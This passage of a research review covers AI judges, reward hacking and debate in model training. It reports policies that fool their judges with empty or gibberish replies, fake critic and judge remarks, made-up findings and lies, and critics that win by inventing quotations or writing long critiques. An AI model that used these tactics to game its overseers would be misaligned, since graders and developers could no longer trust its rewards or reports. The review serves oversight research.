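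The policy had never trained against Llama or Gemma, but they also accepted most of its new mistakes. Requiring all three judges to agree was barely stricter than using Llama alone. If the judges had erred independently, all three would have accepted about 47% of the mistakes (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Instead, all three accepted 55%, and an average of 65% over three runs. Zhou's explanation is that every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, so a more plausible answer gets past all of them.

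Training against the three judges' unanimous verdict was no better. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a fourth judge that had no part in training rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou didn't test debate as a remedy.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem before scoring the answer didn't work either, since it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and to accept the policy's answer only if they matched. This method, called commit-first judging, cut the false-positive rate to 1.2%. Both figures come from a subset of 128 problems.

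The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases. When it didn't commit to its own answer, it apparently let the policy's answer influence its solution. A judge that commits independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should have been at most about 7%.

Commit-first judging in effect uses the judge's own answers as a new answer key. It worked well here because the judge had a large advantage: the same model solved 93% of the problems as the judge and 21% as the policy, in the restricted format. An overseer of a stronger model would be at a disadvantage instead. When Zhou used judges to pick the best of 16 programs, committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own programs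 were mostly wrong.

Zhou also trained the policy on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. This stricter judge accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers and prevented reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the method on programs written by Claude Sonnet 5. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The two best programs in each round served as examples for the next. The table shows how many of 96 programs scored well but failed hidden tests, in two runs each.

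| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90, 93 | 0, 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37, 41 | 50, 75 |

On the first task, the ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. On the second, the judge's own program wrongly accepted badly formed input, so the search favoured programs with the same fault. The success on intervals may have been partly luck, since the judge solved that task only once when Gozel had it try three more times.

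Gozel also checked the default judges in eight popular evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 relevant configurations had the judge commit to an answer first. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the answer already in view, the method that failed in Zhou's experiment.

### Can a judge grade what it can't solve?

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a reference-free judge as one that solves each question again and accepts any answer that matches its own. Suppose a question has *k* possible answers and the judge solves a share *c* of such questions. It then accepts a correct answer with probability *c*. If its mistakes are spread evenly, it accepts a wrong answer with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). The chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is

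AUC = ½ [1 + *c* − (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1)]

An AUC of 50% means the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. With four options and *c* = 60%, the AUC is 73%. With *c* = 25%, it is 50%, so a judge that guesses the answers is useless as a grader. A judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the policy does worse than the formula predicts.

Chen and colleagues compared this ceiling with the performance of a Claude Sonnet judge:

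| Task | Judge solved | Highest AUC predicted | AUC observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | 27% | 54% | 49% |
| Graduate science, four options | 63% | 75% | 74% |
| Factual questions, free answers | 57% | 78% | 74% |

The smaller Claude Haiku reached an AUC of 79% on graduate science, above the predicted ceiling of 69%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this AUC was inflated because it compares answers to different questions. A judge can score well by recognising which questions are easy, without reading the answers. For mathematics and factual questions, they compared only answers to the same question.

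Zhou's results show why the formula gives only an upper bound. A judge that solved 93% of free-answer problems and actually compared answers would have an AUC of about 96%. Zhou's judge could solve that many, but its verdicts before training imply an AUC of 66%. It was able to grade the answers but didn't use that ability until it had to commit.

The model also leaves out cases where checking is easier than solving, such as noticing that an answer has the wrong units. Chen and colleagues limit the model to questions with a single answer and no outside evidence, so it doesn't cover judges that can run code.

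A judge's published test score can be a poor guide to *c*. Claude Sonnet scored 84% on the graduate science questions when Chen and colleagues counted only the ones it finished within its word budget, and 63% when they counted the unfinished ones as failures. It scored 55% on similar but less widely published questions.

In a small follow-up, judges decided which changes to an AI agent's instructions to keep. Two judges that had failed to distinguish right from wrong answers approved harmful changes. One judge that had distinguished them approved no harmful changes, but it rejected so many improvements that the agent ended up no better than with random decisions. There were only two or three runs each, so this is weak evidence about final performance.

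### What the policy inherits

These experiments measure how far a policy fools its judge. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) instead ask what the policy carries over to new questions. In 814 training runs, they taught models with 7–8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" half a point.

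With its default settings, one judge accepted 70–80% of answers, many of them wrong, and policies learned to answer everything, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, the judge accepted only answers it rated above about 98% likely to be right. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer at 96%.

Of the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it could name before training, though it still named the capitals of present-day states. It still had most of this information, since it got 94% of the refused capitals right when Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know".

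An experiment to confirm the cause used a fixed list of verdicts that accepted as many answers as the answer key does, and varied only the twelve verdicts on former states. Llama refused 5% of the unseen capitals when the list accepted all twelve, and 90% when it rejected them all.

The judge–truth gap would not reveal this problem, because a judge that accepts as many answers as the key does starts with a gap of about zero against that key. Yet two of the four judges set to this level made Llama refuse 42% and 38% of the former-state capitals it could answer correctly. Overall accuracy and the abstention rate didn't reveal the loss either, because the policy refused less often elsewhere. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss, because the judges were unsure of the same answers. At the strictest setting, the vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two policies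 lost 85% and 95% of the category.

The policies had memorised individual wrong answers, and their judges' mistakes about them mostly didn't carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points.

Correct knowledge didn't carry over much to new questions either. Policies trained with the answer key, a much stronger judge or a judge shown the reference answer were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model, which answered each question 32 times and abstained when its answers disagreed. Training with these graders corrected only about one in a hundred answers to new questions. This may be particular to factual recall, where learning one capital doesn't help with another, whereas in mathematics a method that works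 on one problem can work on the next.

Yue and Vance therefore tried a grader with no knowledge of its own. If at least 20 of the untrained model's 32 answers to a question agreed, the majority answer became the key for that question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, policies trained with this grader scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the real answer key, on a 100-point scale, and they refused only about 10% of the questions about former-state capitals. The grader did worse where the model was confidently wrong, and finding the right threshold for those cases required some labelled questions.

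The votes came from the untrained model and never changed, which probably mattered. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model rewarded for matching its own majority answers improved at first and then quickly got worse, as the majority answers became less accurate. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the model gives the same answer to every problem.

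### A judge that matched the answer key

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report a much better result. They trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using rewards from a judge with about 27 billion. The judge never saw the reference answers. These are the scores on MATH500, a set of 500 new problems:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% |
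| Random | 72.8% |
| Same underlying model as judge, without special training | 75.5% |
| Specially trained judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The judge also showed no sign of being hacked. Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training.

Agnihotri and Kapoor emphasise calibration, meaning that when the judge gives answers an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% of them should be. They adjusted the judge's probabilities with a formula fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models, so a little ground truth entered through the judge. With their published values, the formula turns a raw 50% into 36% and a raw 90% into 85%.

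Calibration probably isn't what sets this result apart. The adjustment never changes which of two answers the judge prefers, and training depends heavily on how answers to the same problem compare. The ordinary judge in the third row received the same kind of adjustment, and the difference between the two judges was not significant. A comparison with the earlier experiments suggests that the judge's ability to tell right from wrong mattered more:

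| | Zhou | Wang, strongest judge | Agnihotri and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 4 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Judge size | 4 billion | 7 billion | 27 billion |
| Judge's AUC | 66% | 87% | 96% |
| Policy's accuracy | 20.9% → 20.2% | 61% → 61% | 72.2% → 76.8% |
| Gain with answer key | 3 points | 5 points | 5 points |

Wang's policy showed its reasoning, started with fairly high accuracy and could learn from the answer key, but it gained nothing from the judge, so those conditions alone don't explain the success. Wang also found that policies fooled judges less when the judges had a higher AUC, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations. The three experiments also differ in their problems and training methods, so comparing them can't settle the question.

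Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that the benefit may come from a strong judge teaching a weak policy. If so, the result is little evidence about weak judges overseeing strong models. The training problems are also public, so the judge may have memorized some of the answers. The policy results come from a single run per reward, and the team's company built the judge.

The judge did less well when training used only problems the policy mostly failed. Training with the judge reached 74.1% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 75.3% with the answer key, though one run of each isn't enough to show that the difference is real. The judge had become overconfident, giving answers an average 28% chance of being right when only 17% were. The researchers expect about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems to correct this, but haven't tested it.

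### When the yardstick is another judge

Many tasks, such as writing an essay, have no single correct answer to use in a hidden audit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold" judge. The gold judge scored responses from 0 to 9, and smaller judges learned to predict its scores. The team then trained policies against the smaller judges and used the gold judge to rate the results.

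| Smaller judge | Agreement with gold judge (100 = perfect) | Gold judge's final rating of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, learned from scores only | 85.1 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, also copied the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |

All three judges ended up giving their own policies close to full marks. Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses was a poor predictor of training results, since the judge with the highest agreement produced policies that the gold judge rated poorly.

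The high rating in the last row was misleading too. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it consistently used the same tactics to deceive the judge instead of doing the task. The tactics still worked on the gold judge after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against them. They also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On a public creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

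## Is a judge with the reference answer a safe source of reward?

A judge that has the reference answer only needs to compare the policy's answer with it, but policies have still learned to fool such judges. In one training run, the policy stopped solving problems and the judge still accepted about 90% of its replies. Some newer methods use references without showing them to the judge, and one matched the results of training on exact checks.

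| Experiment | Policy had | Judge had | Use of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with no answer | Nothing (fixed replies) | Question, reply, reference | Input |
| Training against a judge with the key | Problem | Answer, reference, sometimes the problem | Input; yardstick |
| Judge trained on references | Task | Task, answer | Training signal for the judge; yardstick |
| Criteria from a model-made reference | Question | Answer, yes/no criteria | Yardstick |
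| Lie-detector routing | Conversation | Responses; a trusted labeller for flagged ones | Training signal for the detector; input for the trusted labeller; yardstick |

### Why exact matching isn't enough

In RLVR, hand-written rules usually compare the policy's final answer with the reference. They can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three sets of rules on mathematics problems. Over 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected 14% of correct answers. This share grew as models got stronger, because the stronger models solved problems with more complicated answers.

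A judge model can handle these cases. It typically gets the question, the policy's solution and the reference, and is told to compare only the final answers and ignore differences in format. The policy gets 1 point for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". Huang and colleagues used a judge with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck the answers that the rules had rejected. The policy then averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with rules alone.

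They then fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate. Among the answers the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%. But after about 450 training steps, the policy began earning rewards with single symbols or long strings of gibberish. Its rewards jumped while its accuracy, as measured by GPT-4o, fell sharply. Even at its best, this policy scored only 55.6%, so the more accurate judge was worse to train against.

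### Replies with no answer in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same problem when a training run collapsed. By the end, 94% of the policy's replies were the same two-word opening phrase with no solution after it. The 72-billion-parameter judge could see the reference answer but accepted nearly all of them.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten fixed replies of this kind, including punctuation marks and stock opening phrases, on five sets of questions. None of the replies contained an answer, so every acceptance was a mistake. The last column gives the highest acceptance rate for any single reply on any one set.

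| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty replies accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (trained to resist) | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The larger Qwen judge was more accurate on ordinary answers but accepted five times as many empty replies. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare their own answer with the reference, ignoring the policy's answer. When they removed the question from the prompt, the larger judge's error rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.6% to 0%. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so their explanation can't be the whole one.

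Asking the judges to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was also unreliable. It lowered the larger Qwen judge's average error rate to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's to 40.4%.

Zhao and colleagues trained the judge in the last row on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 fragments labelled as wrong, each the first sentence of a model-written solution. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) later found new inputs that fooled this judge on up to about 10% of problems. They also hardened another judge. The hardened version did not collapse in any of ten training runs on each of two datasets, while the original had collapsed in five runs on one and three on the other.

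Huang and colleagues recommend judges that give a verdict without writing reasoning, because the policy then has no reasoning to steer. When they trained a policy against one such judge, xVerify, the judge's rewards stayed within half a percentage point of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. The format alone probably doesn't explain this, since the general-purpose judges in the table also answered only "yes" or "no". xVerify's special training on verdicts seems a likelier cause.

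### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

A judge may have many weaknesses that a policy never discovers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. They multiplied how often the policy produces a type of empty reply by how often the judge accepts it:

exposure = 256 × *p* × *f*

Here *p* is the share of the policy's replies that are of this type, *f* is the share of those the judge accepts, and 256 is the number of replies per training step, so exposure is the expected number of rewarded empty replies per step. In one run, the policy produced one type 2.1% of the time and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems, for an exposure of 3.3. The judge accepted another type on 90% of problems, but the policy produced it only 0.6% of the time, for an exposure of about 1.4. The policy exploited the first type.

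The 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never wrote such replies on its own, so Lyu and colleagues planted 14 types of them in its fine-tuning data. They then trained it against seven judges, all of which could see the reference answer. Six of the judges had been 93–99% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers. The policy exploited its judge in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12 of those runs, the type it exploited first had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

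All 12 were among the 21 runs on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem, and a reward counts for more when few of the eight earn one. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the answers, the weight of each reward is

√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*))

This is about 1.9 when *q* is 20%, a typical value for the hard problems, and 0.7 when *q* is 64%, a typical value for the easy ones. An empty reply that fools the judge therefore has over twice the effect on a hard problem as on an easy one. This is a problem for oversight because people most need a judge on hard problems.

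When Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule blocking one type of reply, the policy exploited another type in all four. Where the rule blocked the type that the policy had originally exploited first, exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. Exposure correctly predicted which type the policy exploited first in three of the four repeated runs.

The check takes little work because the empty replies are wrong whatever the question, so nobody has to label them. But it covers only weaknesses that people have thought to test. The experiment also can't show how often exploitation would happen without planted replies. The policy exploited nothing in three runs without them, but Huang, Zhao and their colleagues trained policies that found exploits unaided.

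Newer judges vary. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, rejected nearly every type but accepted one on 85% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B, also released in 2026, accepted no type on more than 1.5% of problems.

### Teaching the judge from references

A judge can also learn from references and then score answers without seeing the references. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026), the judge is given a task and an answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is a reference rather than the policy's work. That probability is the policy's reward. The judge keeps training on references and the policy's latest answers, so a trick that fools it should soon stop working.

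The policy gets information about the references only through its rewards. The judge doesn't see the policy's reasoning, which would reveal who wrote the answer. The table gives accuracy on new problems. The exact checks provide the usual RLVR comparison, and the last column shows accuracy after training the policy directly on the references.

| Task | Exact check as reward | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Copying references |
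|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% | 0.5% |
| Writing arithmetic expressions in code | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| Working out chemical formulas | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 94.5% |

The larger judges matched or beat exact checks, perhaps because they gave partial credit for near misses. But the comparison somewhat favours the judges, since Bou and colleagues trained the policies rewarded by judges for longer than those rewarded by exact checks. They also reported each policy's best score during training, and identifying that score requires an answer key. On chemical formulas, copying the references worked better than any reward method.

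Bou and colleagues also trained a policy to write abstracts of biomedical papers without telling it the field. With a judge that kept learning, nearly all the abstracts ended up biomedical, and they remained varied. They compared this with a fixed Claude Haiku 4.5 judge, which knew the field and saw a real abstract beside each generated one. The fixed judge's rewards rose steadily, but 125 of the policy's last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. The two judges also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of continued training.

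An answer can resemble the reference and still be wrong. In the final experiment, the policy wrote abstracts for grant proposals from their titles alone. Biomedical experts who saw a real and a generated abstract mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. The trained policy's abstracts increasingly cited preliminary findings, which it must have made up, since it had only a title. The judge couldn't penalise this because it had no information about what the researchers had found.

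### Turning a reference into criteria

Another approach is to turn the reference into a list of yes/no criteria, so that the judge sees only the answer and the list. In an earlier method called Rubrics as Rewards, a model writes the criteria from real reference answers. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, do this without a human-written reference:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a question.
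2. A frozen copy of the original model combines them into one answer, which serves as the reference.
3. The frozen copy turns this reference into at least five criteria, such as whether the answer recommends seeing a doctor.
4. A separate judge, GPT-4o, checks each of the eight answers against the criteria. The reward is the share it meets.

On health questions, this raised the scores of three small models by up to 30% relative to their starting scores. For two of the three, the model's own criteria worked about as well as criteria written by physicians. They also worked better than asking the judge whether an answer matched the stand-in reference, so showing a judge less can help.

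GPT-4o also did the final scoring, this time with physicians' criteria, so any mistakes it makes consistently could have helped the policy in both training and the test. The stand-in reference comes from the policy's own answers, so an error that all eight share will probably end up in the criteria. Training stopped helping once the eight answers became too similar for the frozen model to get useful information from their differences.

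### Saving the trusted labeller for suspicious answers

If checking every answer against the ground truth is too expensive, developers can check only the answers most likely to be lies. Cundy and Gleave (2025) introduced a method for this, called SOLiD, in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. A simple classifier learns from labelled examples to detect lies from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Responses the classifier flags go to an expensive, trusted labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one. Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, as in RLHF.

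Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested the method at the research organisation FAR.AI on models with up to 405 billion parameters. They simulated both labellers. Each comparison paired a truthful response, worth 1 point, with a lie, worth 2 points if the detector missed it and −1 if it didn't. The probability of preferring the lie was

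e^(lie's points) / (e^(lie's points) + e^(truth's points))

This gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. The labels therefore favour the truth on average once the detector catches about 38% of lies. But a policy can learn which lies are rewarded, so the detector has to be much better than that. Cundy and Gleave found that policies lied more as the detector caught fewer lies.

With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the training data, 34% of responses from a model with 1 billion parameters were undetected lies after training, compared with 14% for the largest model. Even with the largest model excluded, the share fell as model size increased, as long as the detector caught at least 80% of lies. This is partly because larger models lied less even before reinforcement learning began.

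The method breaks down when the detector's training data doesn't match the task. At a threshold that caught 90% of lies, a detector trained on matching data wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest responses from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 4–14% for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen. If 10% of responses are lies, a matched Llama detector sends about 9% of all responses to the trusted labeller, while a mismatched Qwen detector sends at least 48%. If lies are rare, developers may also use most of their expensive labels to find enough lies to train the detector.

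Another version, which rejects every flagged response without consulting the trusted labeller, worked about as well, even when a mismatched detector flagged up to half of honest responses. The scoring rule may explain this. If the detector flags both responses, the label is a coin flip, so the honest response still wins about 69% of comparisons overall. Hollinsworth and colleagues nevertheless recommend this version only when false alarms are rare.

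The test was also easier than real use because every comparison contained exactly one lie, which anyone reading the conversation could have identified. A lie detector probably wouldn't flag an honest mistake, so a policy could still learn to give wrong answers that aren't lies.

### When there is no key

A judge that needs a reference answer can't be used on questions that nobody has answered. Without one, it has the same weakness as the reference-free judges that Zhou tested. Bou and colleagues' judge can score an answer without a reference, but it kept learning from reference answers to the problems the policy was training on. Nobody has yet tested whether it would stay accurate on problems that have no reference answers. The lie detector needs labelled lies from similar conversations. *Compute as Teacher* needs no human references for training, but its criteria are limited by what the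 model already knows.

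## Can a trained critic make up for the missing answer key?

A trained critic can partly make up for the missing answer key. In the main experiment so far, adding a critic recovered 45% of the accuracy gain that answer-key rewards would have produced, and the policy kept its gains as training continued. But the critic also learned to manipulate the judge, and accuracy collapsed unless the experimenters limited how much the critic could write.

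| Experiment | Solver had | Critic had | Judge had | Use of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate training, harder mathematics | Problem | Problem, solution | Problem, solution, critique | Yardstick; training signal in a comparison run |
| Debate training, easier mathematics | Problem | Problem, solution | Problem, solution, critique | Yardstick; helped tune prompts; training signal in a comparison run |
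| Best-of-N selection | Task | Task, solution | Task, solution, critique | Yardstick; helped choose the tasks |

### One model in two roles

The reference-free judges that Zhou and Wang tested had to find the policy's mistakes by themselves. In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues gave such a judge a critic and trained the critic together with the policy:

1. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solves a competition mathematics problem. It reasons in private and then writes a visible solution.
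2. The same model, now prompted as a critic, reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If the solver wins six of the eight votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
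5. Training updates the model in both roles, while the judge stays frozen.

The baseline is ordinary RLAIF, which leaves out the critic.

After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer. Kenton and colleagues explain in a blog post that they therefore don't mind if the critic lies, as long as its attacks make the solver more accurate.

The judge was at most slightly weaker than the policy. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems, while the policy solved slightly fewer before training and about 8 percentage points more at its peak. The eight votes also come from one model, so they average out random errors but not consistent ones. Using different models might not have helped much, since Carro and colleagues found that panels of AI judges were not significantly more accurate after a debate, even as the panels grew.

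### What the critic added

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The PGR of 45% uses the judge-only runs as the floor. It is imprecise, since the published margins of error imply a range of very roughly 17% to 74%. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics are overconfident because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent.

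The critic had a clearer effect on the judge's reliability. Kenton and colleagues measure this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

*TP* and *FN* count the correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* count the wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. If the judge accepts 63 of the correct solutions and 15 of the 30 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.44. If the policy then makes its wrong solutions more convincing and the judge accepts 27 of the 30, the judge is still right 66% of the time, but its MCC falls to 0 because it now accepts 90% of both correct and wrong solutions.

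Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the policy's rewards rose. The policy learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic, doing so in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters remaining after lunch. The policy answered 128, which didn't account for the possibility that the last letter might arrive after the secretary had typed some of the others. The real judge accepted the solution, which included made-up remarks from a critic who could find no flaws and a judge who found it easy to follow.

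With a critic, the MCC stayed stable much longer, and the policy didn't develop the same tricks. In one case, the solver found the minimum of an expression by assuming a value the variables can't reach. The critic pointed this out in under 100 words, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the solution.

### Knowing when to stop

Under ordinary RLAIF, accuracy rose and then fell. Someone with an answer key could stop training at the peak and end up only about 2 points below debate. Without one, they would see rewards still rising and keep training. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider it more important that debate kept its peak accuracy than that its peak was higher.

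The same problem arises outside mathematics. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions earned rewards for meeting a list of criteria. On new questions, its true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the score it was trained to raise climbed to 72%.

Several proposed solutions reintroduce the ground truth. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answers. The model's performance roughly doubled before collapsing, and the paper suggests using a small set of labelled problems to find the peak. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for stopping bad training runs early. A rule that used only the training loss caught 38.3% of runs with reward hacking and stopped 24.7% of healthy ones. A rule that used evaluation results stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of its alarms were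 correct.

It may also be possible to predict hacking before it becomes common. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), some checkpoints showed hacking in under 5% of answers but scored high on a warning measure. Twenty steps later, their hacking rate averaged 37%. But collecting the test examples for this measure requires the true check, because they are answers that earn a high reward and fail that check.

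Kenton and colleagues' experiment suggests some signs that don't require labels. Anyone reading the baseline's solutions would have noticed the policy impersonating the judge, though ordinary-looking mistakes like those in Wang's experiments would be harder to spot. For debate, Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics from different points in training against each other. Later solvers beat the same critic more often until about 40% of the way through training, when accuracy also levelled off. These matches use only the judge's verdicts, so developers could run them without an answer key. But the win rates would also level off if both sides had merely stopped finding new tricks.

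Debate's advantage here may partly reflect slower training. To keep debate stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Both changes could delay reward hacking even if the critic had no effect. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how ordinary RLAIF would behave at the lower rate.

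### Weaker judges and dishonest players

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. Ordinary RLAIF led to reward hacking sooner with this judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, the weakened judge trained a policy nearly as accurate as the one the standard judge trained with a critique alone. The standard judge didn't benefit from the reply.

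The exchange between critics and solvers made the judge more accurate overall, but in the transcripts neither side argued honestly. Critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Solvers responded with accusations and text in capital letters.

In another test, the prompt told the solver to give a convincing but wrong answer. At first it did, sometimes so clumsily that its solution included a statement that it was supposed to be wrong. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver's accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction, both with and without a critic. With the weakened judge, telling the critic to mislead as well made the judge less reliable but hardly changed the solver's peak accuracy.

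This is little evidence about models that have learned to deceive. The judge still rewarded correct answers more often than wrong ones, so solving the problem was the easiest way to win, and training was likely to undo the instruction's effect. Kenton and colleagues call it a relatively mild stress test and leave learned misalignment to future work.

### Why a smaller gap can be a bad sign

A policy usually earns higher rewards on its training problems than on new ones. Kenton and colleagues found that this gap was much larger under RLVR than with an AI judge, with or without a critic. This might suggest that policies trained with a judge generalise better.

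In their follow-up, which used a fifth of the training data, the gap between rewards on old and new problems grew considerably under RLVR but only a little under RLAIF. A mathematical technique may apply to only a few problems, while a trick that fools the judge can work on nearly all of them. A small gap may therefore mean that the policy has learned a very general way to cheat. RLVR still produced the most accurate policy on new problems.

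### The critic hacks the judge too

When Kenton and colleagues set no length limit on critiques, the critic began writing much longer ones and soon won almost every debate. The judge was biased toward longer arguments, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default in debate training.

The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before writing, whereas the solver has to prepare for any objection. Prompting the critic to be honest didn't help. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But the critic got no reward when the judge accepted the solution, so it learned to object almost every time, just as it did under a more combative prompt.

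The word limits solved this problem, and all three gave similar results, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Even with a limit, critics used bold text and told the judge that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

*RLAC* (2025) deals with empty objections differently. Its critic names a specific requirement that an answer probably fails, and an external validator checks whether it does. Because the validator runs a test, the critic can't win with a forceful but unfounded objection. But the method still needs ground truth, which the validator supplies.

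Theory also suggests that misleading a judge even occasionally could do a lot of damage. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that learn only from the judge's verdicts. It constructs problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes if *k* verdicts are wrong. With *d* = 10 and 1% of verdicts wrong, about 10% of the learner's answers could be wrong, up to a constant factor. A learner that saw labels instead, with 1% of them wrong, could get its error rate down to about 1%.

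These are worst cases, and Kenton and colleagues' policy improved even though the judge made many mistakes. Lechner and colleagues also describe problems that cooperating debaters can learn but opposing ones can't. But the cooperating debaters share the goal of predicting the right answer, and an experimenter can't directly reward that goal without labels.

### Can accuracy rise while the judge gets worse?

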